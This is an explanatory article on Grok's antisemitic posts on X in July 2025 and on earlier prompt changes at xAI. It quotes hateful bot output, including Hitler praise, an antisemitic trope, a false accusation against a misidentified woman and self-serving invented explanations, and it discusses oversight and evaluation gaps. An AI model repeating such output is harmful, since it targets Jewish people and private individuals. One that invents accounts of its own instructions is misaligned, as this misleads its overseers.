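# Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 and the change of instructions behind them

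## What Grok is and how its instructions reach it

For about 16 hours on 7 and 8 July 2025, Grok, the company xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted replies that praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes. In some it called itself "MechaHitler". xAI later blamed a software update, which it said had added old instructions to the text the chatbot works from, and said that the language model itself had not changed.

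A language model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its input, which is everything the surrounding software gives it on that occasion. Grok is the name of both a family of such models and the products xAI has built around them, which is one reason statements about "Grok" can be unclear. Within the model family, Grok 4 succeeded Grok 3 on 9 July 2025, the day after the antisemitic posts.

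Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and launched Grok that November. In March 2025 xAI took over X, so by the time of the July 2025 posts one company made the model, wrote its instructions and owned the site where its answers appeared. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 (Gerut, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, 2026). The company became SpaceXAI that July (Engadget, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). On 4 October Musk said he would rename it SpaceXSI (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026), and the company adopted that name within the month. "xAI" below means the company under any of these names.

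People can use Grok models in several ways. In the Grok app, on grok.com and in the Grok tab inside X, users talk to Grok privately. xAI also sells access through an API, a programming interface that lets developers' own programs send text to a model, usually with instructions the developer has written, and get text back. The @grok bot, which produced the July posts, replies publicly on X when a user tags it. heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* described this as a new option in March 2025.

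In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on the bot in the last seven days of August 2025. xAI had opened the feature to all X users at the start of that month, so traffic in July was probably lower. Over the three months of the study, the bot answered about 62% of requests, and half of its answers had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours. Anyone can read the answers, though, not just the person who asked. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how the bot's answers overlap with X's own fact-checking system, treats this visibility as a structural difference from other uses of language models.

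### From a tag to a public answer

A request to Grok can be as short as "is this accurate?" or "is this real?", two examples from *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). Such a question makes sense only with the post that "this" refers to, so Grok's software first has to fetch the earlier posts in the conversation, called the thread context. Mei and colleagues also needed earlier posts to make sense of Grok's answers. For each answer, they collected the post that asked for it, the post directly above that, and the post that began the conversation, where these existed. It is unclear from their data how far up a long thread Grok's software reads.

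A system prompt is a set of plain-language instructions that the developer places before the user's message each time the model runs. Since May 2025, xAI has posted a version of Grok's system prompt (the public prompt) on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reported that the company began doing so after an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions. The company's GitHub page, under the name SpaceXAI, has prompts for the chat assistant and the @grok bot, stored as templates in a format called Jinja.

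A template is a text with gaps that software fills from other sources, and the software includes some passages only when a condition holds. Volcengine's *Grok 和 Claude 的 prompt 提示词学习*, a post on a Chinese developers' site, reproduces part of a Grok template. This part includes a passage that depends on whether the model can process images, a gap for the user's preferred style, and a gap labelled "dynamic prompt". The template does not show what fills the "dynamic prompt" gap, so someone could read the whole template without knowing the full text the model received. The copy is second-hand and concerns the chat assistant, not the bot.

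The upstream code path is the software that does this fetching and filling. It runs before the model and assembles what the model will read, so a programmer can change the input there without touching the weights or the public prompt. xAI says this happened on 7 July 2025, when an update to the code added a set of old lines, the appended instructions, to the bot's input. The public prompt can also differ from the real one because xAI updated the GitHub copies by hand, as Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out that month.

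The model may need facts that are in neither the thread nor its training data. According to X's help page, Grok can decide whether to search public posts and the web. Grok receives the results as part of its input, and they can include its own earlier posts. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on auditing language models for ideological bias, reprints a Grok 4 system prompt in which xAI tells the model to reject any "inappropriate or vulgar" earlier Grok output that appears in its search results.

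By this point the input holds the system prompt, the thread, any search results and the user's question, and the model receives them as one continuous text. Markers show where each part begins, and training gives a model a tendency to follow the part marked as the developer's. That tendency is all there is. Rules have no separate channel of their own, and an instruction acts on the answer in the same way as a stranger's post does, by making some words more probable and others less. The help page describes the mechanism as next-token prediction, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text until the answer is complete. At each step the model supplies

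p(next token | system prompt, thread, search results, question, answer so far; weights)

and everything between the bar and the semicolon can differ from one reply to the next while the weights stay exactly as they were.

The software then posts the answer on X, often in fewer than 450 characters, according to Czopek. The answer becomes part of the thread, and when another user tags the bot further down, the model may receive it as context.

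### One line of difference

Suppose someone posts a photograph of an empty café with the caption "The new bus lane has killed this street", and another user tags the bot to ask whether that is true. The bot searches and finds that the lane opened three weeks ago and that the café closes on Mondays. In one version of the service, the system prompt contains the line "Point out when evidence is weak", and the bot answers, "One photo can't show that. The lane is three weeks old, and this café is always shut on Mondays." In the other version, the line is "Take a clear position and do not hedge", and the bot answers, "Yes. The lane has been open three weeks and the tables are already empty."

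The weights, question, photograph and search results are the same in both cases. The second instruction contains nothing false and does not mention buses, but it makes a flat "Yes" more likely as the first word, and the rest of the answer then has to continue from that word.

Many edits to real prompts do very little, and a line's effect can depend on the thread the chatbot is replying to. But people who work with these systems know that small edits can have large effects. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that one sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds. xAI has used this in its own products. 404 Media's *Grok exposes underlying prompts for its AI personas* described instructions, left readable on Grok's website, for characters including a doctor, a therapist and one whose prompt contains the sentence "You are a crazy conspiracist."

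A change to the system prompt can take effect in minutes. To change the weights, a developer has to run large amounts of text through the network, adjust the numbers, of which Grok-1, the first model in the family, had 314 billion, and then load the new weights onto the servers. A system prompt is a short text added to the input for every reply, so a new line works from the first reply after the company puts it into service. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, made the same point when explaining a shift in Grok's answers on the morning of 8 July (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*).

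xAI can repair faults just as quickly by changing the instructions. A week after the antisemitic posts, Willison (2025) described how the company responded when the new Grok 4 was giving its surname as "Hitler". It added lines telling the model to distrust outside sources about its own identity, and later added the words "even when asked" to the instruction.

A post-release change is any change to a product already in use, whether to its weights, instructions, tools or code. Scrutiny of these changes varies widely. New weights are expensive and tend to arrive with a launch, and developers usually test them first. Whether anyone reviews a new line in a prompt depends on the company's own procedures and on whether its staff follow them, unless some outside rule applies.

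### What a test covers

A model evaluation tests the language model, usually before release and with instructions the testers choose. A product test examines the whole running service, with the instructions, tools and inputs it actually has. An evaluation samples answers under one system prompt, but the product may run under another, so the evaluation's results may not apply to it. A model might decline to praise Hitler in ten thousand trials with a neutral prompt, then praise him in the first trial with a different one. Detecting this would require testing the model with that second prompt or one close to it.

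Evaluations are still useful. Training can make a model keep refusing under a wide range of instructions, and testers can try hostile prompts to find where it stops refusing, though they cannot try them all. Grok's language model could be part of the cause of the posts even if, as xAI stated, it had not changed, because the weights determine how a model responds to a bad instruction.

There is some evidence that a tested model can behave very differently from the product people use. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to pseudo-science, tested more than 25 model versions from four developers, both by script through the APIs, with 20 to 30 repetitions per condition, and by hand on the free web pages. The "Fast" versions of Grok, which power the default Grok on X, behaved differently from all the other Grok versions, whose results were similar to those of competing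 models. Testing one of those other versions through the API would therefore have revealed little about what most people on X were getting. The researchers also stopped using an intermediary service that passes requests on to many developers' models, because its scores differed by up to 10 points from those they got by connecting directly. Even the web tests did not cover the @grok bot, which works from a public thread.

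Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied the bot in *@Grok Is This True?*, using 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival service, between February and September 2025. Grok's verdicts agreed with those of human fact-checkers about 54% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64% of the time, so the shortfall is smaller than it looks. Grok models reached through the API agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot did. That gap could come from the bot's instructions, its model version, the short format of its posts or its search results, and comparing the overall agreement rates cannot separate these causes.

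An ablation can show which part of a prompt causes an effect. The tester removes one part at a time, keeps everything else fixed and sees whether the effect goes away. To test three suspect lines, the tester asks the model the same questions with all three present and then with each one missing in turn, repeating each version many times because answers vary from run to run. If either of two lines is enough to produce the effect alone, removing just one changes nothing, and the tester may wrongly conclude that neither line matters.

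Developers publish their evaluation results in a model card (some call it a system card), a report on a model's tests, limits and safeguards. A card normally describes one model as it was at release. If the developer rewrites the system prompt a month later, the card does not change, so an outside reader cannot tell from it whether the results still apply to the service.

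## February to May 2025: two earlier changes to Grok's instructions

Soon after Grok 3 came out in the third week of February 2025, some users asked it who in the United States deserved the death penalty. It named Donald Trump in some screenshots and Musk in others. Igor Babuschkin, the co-founder who led xAI's engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure". According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI stopped these answers by adding a line to the system prompt that kept Grok from commenting on such cases. The company said a permanent fix would follow once staff had found the cause. Developers often patch chatbots this way. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes Drew Breunig's review of the 17,000-word system prompt of Claude, a chatbot from xAI's rival Anthropic, which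 found many such "hotfixes".

### An instruction to ignore sources

That weekend, users found another line in Grok 3's prompt. VentureBeat reported that Wyatt Walls, a user who posts about AI and law, had shared screenshots of an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Czopek, some users found it by asking Grok who spread the most misinformation and getting it to share its "thought process". The line was part of Grok's instructions for using search results, so it restricted the sources Grok could use but didn't dictate a conclusion. Someone who read only the answer couldn't tell which sources had been left out.

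The instruction didn't work very well. In an archived conversation that Euronews (2025) examined, Grok disclosed the instruction and still called Musk "a notable contender" for the title of biggest disinformation spreader on X. After xAI removed the line, Euronews found that Grok answered the question simply with "Elon Musk". The line probably softened the earlier answer, but Grok's answers vary from run to run, and this comparison is too small to be sure.

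Babuschkin confirmed the change on X on 23 February. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quoted him as explaining that an employee had added the line "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" because they thought it would help. Babuschkin wrote that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said Musk was never involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. The reports don't give the time it was added, but Grok 3 was about a week old at most, so it can have run with the line for only a few days.

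It remained unclear how the line got through. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked on X whether people could change Grok's system prompt without review. The Decoder reported that a review did take place but missed the change before a larger update went live. If so, making approval compulsory would not have kept the line out.

Babuschkin also argued that the affair showed "the system is working as it should", because xAI left its prompts open for users to see. This was only partly true. Grok would often reveal its prompt when users pressed it, but the prompt contained a rule against displaying it. Babuschkin said the rule was there to keep the text from appearing in ordinary replies. Users had no official copy of the prompt, so they had to rely on Grok's own account of it.

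Removing the line also did not settle how Grok would answer. When The Decoder repeated the question in April, both Grok 2 and Grok 3 replied that the biggest spreader of misinformation was hard to identify, and they gave the same answer when the question was reworded. xAI said the prompt had not changed, according to *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The Decoder suspected other controls, such as further training of the model. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for openness about such controls. Different search results could also have changed the answers.

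### South Africa in unrelated replies

The February instruction had affected the answers people got when they asked Grok a question themselves. By May the @grok bot was answering in public, so anyone scrolling past could see the effects of a bad instruction.

On Wednesday 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white farmers there are the victims of an organised campaign of killing. Czopek found no evidence that the country has sponsored or organised such killings. When a baseball fan account asked for the season statistics of Gunnar Henderson, a Baltimore Orioles player, Grok replied four minutes later with a passage on farm murders and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer", according to NZCity's *For hours, chatbot Grok wanted to talk about a 'white genocide'* (2025), a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC. Another user asked how often the streaming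 service HBO Max had changed its name. Grok correctly answered that the name had changed twice, then began discussing South Africa.

Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok by posting a photo she had taken at a dog show and asking "is this true?" The answer began with white genocide. The photo was her own, so an argument elsewhere in the thread is unlikely to have steered the bot. Golbeck told the Associated Press, in a report that Newsday (2025) carried, that someone had evidently "hard-coded" the response, because the answers kept making nearly identical points. A line in the system prompt would have the same effect, since the model receives it with every request. It would also explain why the wording varied, which fixed text inserted by software would not.

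The instruction changed the subject of the bot's answers far more than their conclusions, and many of the replies didn't endorse the claim. In the answer about Henderson, the bot added that, according to official data, farm murders resulted from broader crime.

Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at The New York Times, was the first to document the replies, according to The Decoder. *Employee's Change Caused xAI's Chatbot to Veer Into South African Politics* (The New York Times, 2025) reports that users began to notice them on Wednesday afternoon. xAI later said the change was made at about 3:15 AM Pacific time (6:15 AM Eastern) but gave no end time. The altered instruction may therefore have been in use for six hours or more before anyone remarked on the replies. They stopped within a few hours of being noticed, and many were deleted.

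xAI published its explanation late on Thursday, nearly two days after the change. VentureBeat reprinted the whole statement. In it xAI wrote of "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the "Grok response bot", which had directed the bot to give "a specific response on a political topic". The change broke company policy, and whoever made it had circumvented the existing code review for prompts. Much of the press reported that an employee was responsible. xAI's statement implies this, since one of its remedies was to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, but it doesn't name or describe anyone.

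People suspected Musk, who had often promoted the claim. The day before, he had shared a video of white crosses along a South African road with the comment "So many crosses", and users had asked the bot about the claim that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. It replied that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* emphasized this sequence, but acknowledged that it had no proof of Musk's involvement and that staff might have acted to please him. The sequence suggests a motive, but several people at xAI could have had the same one.

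xAI never published the text of the line. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and newspaper columnist, asked Grok for its instructions and received what it presented as a verbatim copy. The copy contained an order to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to reflect it in replies "even if the query is unrelated". Tufekci warned that Grok might have made this up. A model that has read a day of posts about its own strange behaviour can easily write a plausible instruction to account for it.

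Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, proposed a different mechanism, which Landymore described in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*. Grok had mentioned a "Post Analysis" in several replies. Fraser guessed that a second model, hidden from users, searched the web and X, wrote this analysis and passed it to the bot. He thought someone had given the instruction to this second model, in which case anyone who asked the bot for its system prompt would find nothing wrong with it. Computer scientists who spoke to 404 Media for *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) thought an edit to the system prompt was more likely, because that is the quickest and crudest way to change a chatbot's output. xAI's reference to the bot's "prompt" supports their view, but outsiders could not rule out Fraser's explanation without seeing the instruction and knowing where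 it was added.

### Doubt about the Holocaust

On 15 May, a day after the South Africa replies, Grok told a user that mainstream sources put the number of Jews murdered by Nazi Germany at around six million. It then said it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence" and added that numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". It also called the scale of the tragedy undeniable. Historians have abundant primary evidence for the figure, including German records and population data from before and after the war.

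When another user asked about this the next day, the bot blamed an unauthorised change to its programming on 14 May, "corrected by May 15", which had made it question mainstream narratives. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) attributed this explanation to the bot. Other sources attributed it to xAI, including the newsletter item *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* and a July letter from members of Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). The letter cited xAI's statement of 15 May, but that statement doesn't mention the Holocaust, and The Decoder wrote on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the change was connected to the bot's remarks about the Holocaust. The evidence for a connection is therefore mainly the bot's own explanation, which is weak evidence, for the reasons Tufekci gave.

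Another possible cause is an instruction that xAI had approved. The system prompt it published on GitHub that Thursday included the lines "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." The New York Times collected other replies from that week that showed similar skepticism. One gave a 60 to 70 percent likelihood that the 2024 attempt on Trump's life had been at least partly staged. Another expressed caution about mainstream reports on the career of the actor Timothée Chalamet. A secret instruction about South Africa is unlikely to have caused doubts about a film actor, but a general instruction to distrust the media might have.

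The approved lines can't be the whole explanation either. The Decoder found that by 21 May Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources, and ABC reported around the same time that the lines were still in use. Perhaps xAI had changed something else, or the lines had produced the earlier answers only occasionally. If the approved prompt did contribute, blaming the unauthorised edit would have left part of the problem in place. A French inquiry later examined Holocaust denial by Grok.

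### What xAI promised

In its statement of 15 May, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub "starting now", so that the public could review and comment on every change. It also promised to add checks to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and respond to incidents that automated systems missed.

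If xAI had been publishing Grok's full system prompt in February, readers could have found the February line without coaxing Grok to reveal it, and could have trusted the text. Publication offers less protection against a change like the one in May, because someone willing to get round the company's review has no reason to copy the result to GitHub. Readers would then see a prompt without the change while Grok ran on the altered one. xAI's promise also covered only system prompts, so text that the upstream code path adds to the input, instructions to a second model of the kind Fraser suspected, and changes to the weights could all stay hidden. Willison found that one of the lines xAI blamed for the July posts never appeared in the published history.

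GitHub lets outsiders submit a pull request, a proposed edit that the owners of the files can accept or refuse. Within days of the invitation to comment, a programmer with no connection to xAI, posting as ExistentialEnso, proposed the line "Be sure to always regard claims of 'white genocide' in South Africa as true". An xAI engineer accepted it, only days after the company had said that the change of 14 May violated its policies. According to ABC, xAI reversed the edit before it could take effect on X. Because xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, an edit there may not have reached the bot at all. ExistentialEnso concluded that a "rogue employee" would find it even easier to make such a change.

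The second promise, compulsory review, would stop one person from adding an instruction to the live prompt alone, which is what xAI said had happened in May and what Babuschkin had described in February. It would not stop a reviewer from approving a bad instruction or missing one in a large update. Reviewers also cannot reliably predict what the model will do with an instruction by reading it, and xAI did not promise to test edits before they went live. It also did not specify whether "the prompt" included text added by other code, or whether a rule for employees would bind Musk. In their July letter, the lawmakers asked xAI which checks it had actually put in place and gave it until 11 August to answer.

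Monitoring could shorten the time a bad edit stays in place, though it would not prevent one. The May change went in while most of California was asleep, and users and reporters drew attention to the problem. Staff on a night shift could have seen Grok discussing farm murders under baseball videos and switched it off by morning. The February change would have been harder to spot, because it made Grok leave out certain sources, and an answer with a source missing looks much like any other. The traffic that Mei and colleagues measured in late August works out at roughly 26,000 answers an hour, if Grok replied at its usual rate. Traffic in May was probably lower, but a team could still have read only a small sample of the answers, and would have had to rely on software or users' complaints to choose which ones.

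## June to 8 July 2025: the new instructions and the antisemitic posts

In mid-June 2025 Grok told an X user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that this has been true since at least 2001. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a version that would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge". On 21 June he asked X users for "divisive facts" to train it on, ones that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Czopek found many false claims among the replies, including that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. It is unclear whether xAI trained Grok on any of the replies.

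On the morning of Friday 4 July, Musk wrote that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users "should notice a difference". Ha (2025) pointed out in *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’* that he didn't say what the improvements were. He could have meant new weights, a new prompt or a change in how the bot chose its sources, though the public prompt had not yet changed.

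### 5 to 7 July: the first replies and the public edit

Users tried out Grok over the holiday weekend, and by Sunday two exchanges had reached the press. In one, a user asked the @grok bot whether electing more Democrats would be a bad thing. It answered yes, called this "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. When the same user asked about Republicans, it answered no. Someone else said that xAI's published prompts hadn't changed.

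The other exchange, on Saturday 5 July, was about Hollywood. *No, Grok, No*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, recounts it. A popular post claimed that films become almost impossible to enjoy "once you know", and a user asked Grok, "Once I know what?" The post hadn't explained, but Grok answered with ideological bias, "anti-white stereotypes" and forced diversity. A second user asked if this was true, and Grok confirmed it. A third asked whether "a particular group" ran Hollywood and put such themes into films. Grok's answer began "Yes, Jewish executives" and said that critics believed these executives' influence made films progressive. When the third user asked what the group hoped to achieve, Grok offered theories about the group's motives.

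The question about "a particular group" was leading, and many people on X would have known which group the user meant. But Grok had answered differently in June, when it called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic, according to eWeek. NBC News made the same comparison, and *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* (Belanger, 2025) repeated it. The two replies suggest a change but can't prove one, because the questions were worded differently and Grok's answers vary anyway.

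Grok still did not consistently support Musk's politics. That same Saturday, it told users that cuts to the weather services, made by Trump and pushed by Musk, had contributed to deaths in that weekend's floods in Texas, and added, "Facts over feelings." When a user asked about contact with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok answered in the first person as if it were Musk, describing a brief visit to Epstein's New York home with "my ex-wife". Belanger, who took this reply from NBC News, does not say when Grok posted it, but thezvi places it before the worst of the posts.

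xAI changed the public prompt after the Hollywood exchange. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* (2025) puts the edit at 7:01 PM Eastern time (4:01 PM Pacific) on Sunday 6 July. For questions about current events, subjective claims or statistics, Grok was now to look for sources representing all sides and "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". It was also told to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were "well substantiated". It was never to mention these instructions unless a user asked directly.

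Wyatt Walls, who had shared screenshots of the February instruction, noticed that xAI had also removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about posts on X and web search results. Most press reports concentrated on the new wording, but the removal could matter at least as much, because Grok answers largely from those posts and search results.

The evidence favours Sunday 6 July as the date of the change. The Verge gives the time to the minute, Walls wrote on Tuesday that the change was two days old, and The Decoder, summarising an analysis by The New York Times, also dates it to 6 July. Quiroz-Gutierrez, relying on Lucas Hansen of CivAI, put it on Monday 7 July. Hansen may have been thinking of a later edit, since eWeek mentions several further prompt updates between Sunday and Tuesday.

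Even an exact time on GitHub only shows when xAI posted the text, and Grok could have been using the new lines earlier. Its replies about Hollywood may be a sign of this. In one, Grok called the complaint about films "substantiated by extensive critiques", and in another it wrote that critics "substantiate" the point about Jewish executives. This odd use of the verb is close to the wording that appeared on GitHub a day later, though that may be a coincidence. The Verge also acknowledged that xAI might have made changes it hadn't published.

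On Monday 7 July, Grok's posts still defended its Hollywood answers. In one reproduced by MobileSyrup, it wrote that some people found its response biased, but that the patterns were "well-documented in critiques". At about 11 PM Pacific time that night, xAI deployed a code update without notifying users. It later blamed the update for the antisemitic posts that followed, and gave the time of the deployment in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

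### 8 July: "Cindy Steinberg"

An X account under the name Cindy Steinberg welcomed the deaths in the Texas floods and called white children "future fascists". The account was probably a troll. Its profile photo was of another woman, who later said she hadn't known about the account, according to The Post Millennial, which cites Rolling Stone. Newser's *Musk's Chatbot Begins Calling Itself 'MechaHitler'* describes how Grok apparently absorbed a torrent of antisemitic abuse directed at the account.

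Grok introduced the name Cindy Steinberg into a conversation about a TikTok video. On Tuesday morning, a user posted a screenshot of the video, in which a young woman was reacting to a sexist comment about women in the military. Another user asked Grok, "Who is this lady?" Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update* reproduces Grok's answer, which identified the woman as Steinberg, a "radical leftist", gave an X account as hers and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children. The answer ended, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say."

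Gizmodo's *‘Round Them Up’* explains that antisemites on X commonly post the last phrase in response to Jewish-sounding names, to suggest that Jews are behind whatever has gone wrong.

Grok had also misidentified the woman. NPR found what appears to be the same video on TikTok as early as 2021, four years before the floods, and the X account Grok tagged seems to have had nothing to do with her. Mediaite's account of the thread includes no mention of floods or Jews before Grok's. The accusation and the slur probably came from other posts Grok had found on X. CBS News reported that users who looked into it thought Grok was drawing on far-right troll accounts.

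Several people asked what the remark about the surname meant. Grok told one that people with surnames like Steinberg, "often Jewish", kept appearing in left-wing activism. It gave another what it called a starter pack of such names. Mediaite lists Shapiro, Goldstein and Cohen among the names Grok gave. Users also told Grok that it had the wrong woman. It agreed several times, but then went back to writing about Steinberg, sometimes in the same conversation.

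By then the far right had noticed Grok's posts. Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, wrote that "incredible things are happening". Under his post, a user wanted Grok to name the person from 20th-century history who could best handle "this problem". It answered "Adolf Hitler, no question", saying he would "spot the pattern" and act on it.

Reporters disagree on what "this problem" was. Belanger took it to be the floods, while NPR and Gizmodo took it to be Jews. Grok's reply treated it as "anti-white hate". The user was writing under a post by Torba that celebrated the bot's antisemitism, so the meaning was fairly plain. The reply had drawn about 50,000 views and been deleted by the time Belanger wrote about it. When a user asked what Hitler would do and why it would work, Grok described round-ups, the removal of rights, and camps, and recommended them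 because they were total.

The reports give few exact times for these posts. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article on Grok's shift to the right appeared at 10:53 AM Eastern (7:53 AM Pacific) and doesn't mention Hitler or Steinberg. Gizmodo reproduces a post stamped 12:25 PM, with no time zone, in which a user asked Grok for more "Steinberg-like times" and got a list of Jewish academics and activists. So the posts probably became widely known during the morning in California. Grok could have been writing similar posts since 11 PM the night before, when fewer Americans were awake to see them.

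Members of Congress later wrote to Musk that Grok had repeated a trope used by neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour. Their letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025), doesn't name the trope or explain the count, but the trope was most likely "every damn time". At the late-August rate of about 26,000 answers an hour, 100 would be roughly one answer in 260, or a larger share if Grok gave fewer answers an hour in July. Even so, most people who tagged Grok in that hour would not have received the trope in reply, and a person checking a few dozen answers at random could easily have missed it.

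### What users asked for and what Grok added

Some of the most widely shared posts answered people who wanted something outrageous. "MechaHitler" is a robotic Hitler from the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. In the exchange that thezvi discusses, Grok was offered the names "MechaHitler" and "Gigajew" and chose MechaHitler as "efficient, unyielding". For thezvi, this made it a stretch to write that Grok had proclaimed itself MechaHitler, "but only a bit", because Grok could have picked the other name and nobody had made it praise the one it chose. According to ACS, Grok also used the name in several other posts. It later called the whole thing "pure satire".

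Users also prompted Grok to write violent rape narratives about Will Stancil, a liberal commentator. Stancil shared screenshots on the social network Bluesky in which the bot appeared to suggest that it would rape him, and he asked for lawyers to help him sue X. In one thread, quoted by The Post Millennial, the bot told readers to "stay legal" and called rape a serious crime, then said that Stancil might sue. The bot could still produce a warning, but it no longer refused the request. These posts were not about Jews, which suggests that its restraints had weakened more generally.

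Several openly neo-Nazi accounts pressed Grok to endorse another Holocaust. One, called "Aryan Awakening", asked about "the solution". Grok replied that Hitler's efficiency "had its appeal", but recommended spreading knowledge instead of killing. When the user pressed again, Grok called the targets parasites. Grok also played along with critics. One user told it that it was now "literally Hitler", and it answered "pass the mustache". Another called it "GroKKK", after the Ku Klux Klan.

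The original remark about the surname is different, because the user had asked only who the woman was. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* found other material that nobody had requested. Grok brought up Steinberg in unrelated threads. In another thread it wrote "88", a neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler" (H is the eighth letter of the alphabet). No one had asked for the number, but Grok had already written "Heil Hitler" there, and a user had helped to set the tone by asking it for a joke about the Holocaust.

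Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This describes the MechaHitler and Stancil posts fairly well, but it doesn't explain the answer to "Who is this lady?", where complying would have meant naming the woman or saying it couldn't identify her.

The evidence also has limits that make it hard to sort every post. Most of it is screenshots, which may leave out earlier posts in the thread. According to thezvi, users can also put invisible instructions into messages to Grok, so a reply that looks spontaneous may have been prompted by them. And people shared the worst examples they could find. One reader, Anna Salamon, spent ten minutes looking through Grok's posts and found some she disliked, but nothing as bad as the MechaHitler headlines had led her to expect. Grok told a Jewish user who asked about genocidal "solutions" that it opposed them. Early reports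 indicated that Grok was behaving normally in the private tab inside X, and that only the public bot had changed.

Posts in other languages are harder still to classify. Grok made offensive remarks about Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, and about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and religious values. Musk Watch reports that the authorities in both countries had responded by Wednesday 9 July. NPR also mentions tirades in other languages, but neither outlet quotes the posts or the questions that led to them. The reports do show that Grok's offensive posts were not limited to English or to the Steinberg story.

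### How the posts came to an end

xAI later stated that it "observed undesired responses" on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once. It switched the bot off at about 3:13 PM Pacific time, a little over 16 hours after the code update. Even if staff noticed the posts only at the end of the morning, Grok went on answering in public for another three hours. In New York it was already 6:13 PM, which is why some reports have the bot stopping in the afternoon and others in the evening.

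The shutdown came in stages. Grok first stopped replying in text and sent only images to users who tagged it, then stopped producing images too.

xAI was deleting posts before it stopped the bot, and users asked Grok where they had gone. In one reply it suggested that "higher-ups at xAI" were responsible. At around 6 PM Eastern, minutes before the shutdown, it called the Hitler post "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration" and condemned Nazism. To someone else it described the same post as "a sarcastic jab at a troll". These explanations contradict each other, and the first also conflicts with xAI's later statement that the model hadn't changed. Like the bot's account of the May change, they are weak evidence of what went wrong.

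At about 7 PM Eastern, xAI posted a notice on Grok's account. It said it was removing "inappropriate posts" and, "since being made aware of the content", had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X. It gave no details of the ban. It thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it identify where training could be improved, although by its later account training was not the cause.

The notice supports other evidence that people outside xAI alerted it to the posts. Users had been posting screenshots and complaining for hours, and the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, had called Grok's output "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (Burke, 2025) reports that the removals followed complaints from both. In May xAI had promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.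 The team may have noticed some of the posts independently, but the notice doesn't mention it. If the team was working overnight, it either missed the posts or did not get them stopped.

The Verge confirmed in *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise* (2025) that the public prompt still contained the "politically incorrect" line after the notice was out and Grok had begun answering only with images. xAI removed the line late on Tuesday. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* gives the reverse order, with Grok switching to images after the removal. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick, a senior fellow at the American Immigration Council, spotted the deletion on GitHub and pointed out that other recent changes were still in place. At that stage the press treated the line as the most likely cause, and outsiders did not know about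 the code update. Some of the antisemitic posts were still online after xAI had begun deleting them, and users had copied many of the others to other sites.

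## July and August 2025: xAI's explanation

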